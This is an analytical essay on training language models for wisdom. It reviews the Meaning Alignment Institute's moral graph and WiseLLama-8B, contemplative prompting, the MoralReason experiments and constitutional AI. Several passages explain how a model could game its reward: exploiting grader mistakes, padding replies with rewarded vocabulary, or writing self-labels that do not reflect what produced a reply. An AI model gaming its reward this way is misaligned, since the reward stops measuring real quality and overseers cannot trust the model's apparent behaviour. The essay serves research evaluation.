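The first approach is to grade answers against the best value for the situation. Suppose a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The model being trained writes several replies, and a language model identifies the context, which might be that someone lacks motivation. The developer looks up the highest-ranked value for that context. If it is "Igniting Curiosity", human or AI graders rate how well each reply follows that value. If the parent later writes about losing his temper and feeling terrible, the context changes and the developer looks up the value for the new one.

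One advantage of this method is that it asks graders a fairly narrow question. But the grade measures how closely a reply follows the card, and a reply can closely follow a card about curiosity and still miss that the boy can't read the worksheet. A reply can also earn credit just for discussing curiosity, especially from a lenient grader.

The second way is to train a reward model on the ranking itself. For each question, the language model writes one reply for every value that applies. The developer then pairs the replies and, in each pair, marks the reply based on the higher-ranked value as better. Four applicable values would give six pairs per question, and no grader has to read them.

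This takes little work, but it assumes that a wiser value always produces a wiser reply. A clumsy reply based on curiosity would count as better than an excellent one based on discipline. The reward model might also learn to recognise superficial differences, such as a warmer tone in the replies about curiosity. And if the order comes from PageRank, the voters didn't decide most of it, because they approved 100 arrows and 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs.

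Klingefjord and colleagues think a moral graph should be less prone to overoptimisation than other targets. Each value applies only in its own context, and contexts change during a conversation, so training is less likely to push one value to an extreme everywhere. They also argue that values are closer to what people care about than goals or preferences are. The first argument is reasonable, though they concede that overoptimisation could still occur within a context. As for the second, even if the cards perfectly expressed what people care about, a grader would still have to judge whether a reply followed them, and the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

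They did not train a model for that paper. They showed a sample conversation in which GPT-4, following a prompt, looked up suitable cards before each reply to a parent whose child didn't want to take his Ritalin. One of the researchers played the parent. The conversation illustrates how the cards might guide a model, but the researchers did not ask anyone to compare the advice with an ordinary chatbot's.

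### What the Meaning Alignment Institute built

The researchers wrote in 2024 that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In his funding proposal, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers. In his two-sentence final report on the grant, he wrote that the money came from other sources and referred readers to the institute's newsletter.

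The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* in 2024. The team trained it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, using imitation and direct preference optimisation on synthetic conversations. To create these, the team collected and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. They then used a series of prompts to have a language model identify what deserved attention in each situation and write a reply that took those considerations into account.

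The project therefore kept the format of the values cards but not the vote. According to the model card, the developers' description of the model, a chain of prompts produced the considerations. Neither the 500 Americans nor a moral graph appears in it. Even if WiseLLama-8B gave excellent advice, that would not be evidence of how well the crowd had ranked the values.

The model also labels parts of its replies with the consideration behind them. In the card's example, someone is looking for forbidden thrills, and the model suggests extreme sports and attaches a label about feeling fully alive. The institute says these labels make the model's decision-making transparent. Readers can use them to see what a reply is supposed to be about, which makes it easier to criticise. But the model learned to write the labels the same way it learned to write the advice, so a label may not describe what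 produced the text next to it.

The card reports no evaluation, not even a comparison with the version of Llama the model started from, and says there is no accompanying paper. The later paper on full-stack alignment doesn't provide an evaluation either. In it, Edelman and colleagues note that using the winning values to generate or select replies is not part of the elicitation method.

### Other attempts to make models wiser

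In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) tried to get wiser answers from GPT-4o by changing its instructions. They prompted it to reflect on four principles from Buddhist traditions, separately and in combination, before answering 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. The principles were mindfulness, "emptiness" (holding beliefs and goals lightly), non-duality (loosening the boundary between self and other) and boundless care. A language model graded the replies on seven criteria. Most of the contemplative prompts led to significantly better scores than adding no prompt.

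The result supports the claim that such prompts make replies safer by that grader's standards. It is much weaker evidence that they make replies wiser, because the benchmark consists of harmful prompts, where a good reply mostly has to avoid helping or encouraging harm. The baseline was also easy to beat, since any instruction to think about the consequences might have produced a similar gain. A prompt of the same length that asked for care in plain words would have been a better baseline.

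In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one to reason like a utilitarian, one like a deontologist and one like a virtue ethicist. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to work out which action each theory recommends in each dilemma, and treated its answers as correct. They trained each copy on 119 dilemmas and tested whether the training carried over to 50 new ones. A score from 0 to 1 measured how far a copy's choices favoured each theory.

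| Theory | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no improvement) |

The first two results show that reinforcement learning can change which moral theory a model applies to unfamiliar cases, even with few examples. They probably overstate the change somewhat, because the researchers chose the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the test dilemmas. The deontological copy got worse after the halfway point of its run.

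Virtue ethics is the theory closest to practical wisdom, and training for it only lowered the score. An and Du think the model already leaned so far towards virtue that there was little left to gain. The answer key may instead have been harder to learn. A utilitarian can often compare the likely results of two actions, but what a person of good character would do depends more on the details of the case, as we would expect from Swartwood's argument. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

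The reward also shows how vocabulary gets into training. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the action in the answer key and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. An and Du set this limit so that the bonus could never make up for a wrong choice. The limit works, because a wrong choice with the full bonus earns 1 point and a right choice with no bonus earns 3. But a right choice with seven of the words earns 5, so the model still had a reason to use them whether or not they helped its reasoning.

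Wisdom scores can also be too similar to train on. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave a questionnaire to nine families of language models. Their average for practical wisdom was 90.4 out of 100, the highest of the five virtues measured, and the families differed less on it than on courage, temperance or justice. If nearly every answer scores about 90, picking the highest-scoring one changes little, and much of the difference between scores may be noise. The models may simply recognise the approved option, so the high average doesn't establish that they are already wise.

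### Asking for good judgment in words

Developers could train a model for wisdom without using a scale that breaks it down into 28 statements or five criteria. In constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a written principle, which could be as short as "choose the wiser answer".

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that this idea "could work" but raised two objections. Nobody would know which values the model was applying, so nobody could audit them. Nobody could make sure they were the best values available either, since the model might have learned average ones or ones that its training data unfairly favoured.

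The first objection describes a real drawback, but developers could still learn something about the model's values. They could give it many pairs of answers that differ in one consideration and estimate from its choices how much weight it gives each consideration. Keswani and his co-workers did much the same with people who chose between kidney patients. The resulting estimates would be harder to read than a values card, but unlike a card alone, they would describe what the model does.

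The second objection also applies to the moral graph, since GPT-4 wrote its cards and stories. The lay ratings in Glück's interview study also suggest that an everyday understanding of the word "wisdom" may be enough to judge it fairly well. A model that has learned how people use the word might judge as well as those raters, at least when the answers differ as much as the interviews did.

Edelman and his co-workers object more broadly to stating values as plain text, as in constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam from a model whose principles require it to be helpful. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The word "helpful" fits all three. When developers add another principle to fix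 one case, they can't predict how it will affect other cases.

They are right that the word doesn't settle the case, but a values card wouldn't fully settle it either. A card might direct the model's attention to what the student will understand next month, which would rule out handing over the answers. Someone would still have to judge whether to refuse or explain, and how much it matters that the student is about to fail the course.

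OpenAI has since moved further towards relying on judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec keeps human oversight and fixed limits, and models are meant to use judgment within them.

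Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want developers to go beyond preventing harm and train models to support human flourishing. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They point out that written principles can describe virtues as well as prohibitions, and that Anthropic already trains its models for traits such as curiosity and honesty. They also warn that a model with a fixed idea of the good life could become paternalistic, and want users and communities to decide what the model should help them become. They present this as a research agenda rather than a full solution.

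Training a model on written principles removes the need for a wisdom scale, but something still has to judge the answers. If a model rewrites its own drafts to make them wiser, it has to judge what was unwise about them. If it compares pairs of answers, a reward model usually turns the comparisons into a number, which the language model can overoptimise like any other. A grader that favours long, balanced answers will train the model to write them, however detailed the grader's instructions are.

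Developers could test whether the crowd's ranking adds anything by training several copies of one model on the same questions. One copy would learn from the moral graph, another from the same graph with its ranking shuffled, and a third from a grader who picks the wiser answer. The shuffled copy is necessary because models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward's content. Mahmoud and colleagues cite experiments in which models made substantial gains from spurious rewards. People not involved in the training would then compare the copies' advice without knowing which copy gave it, including on pairs of problems where one detail changes what a wise person would do. If the graph did no better than the shuffled version, the crowd's ranking would have added nothing to the advice, even if participants thought the process was fair.
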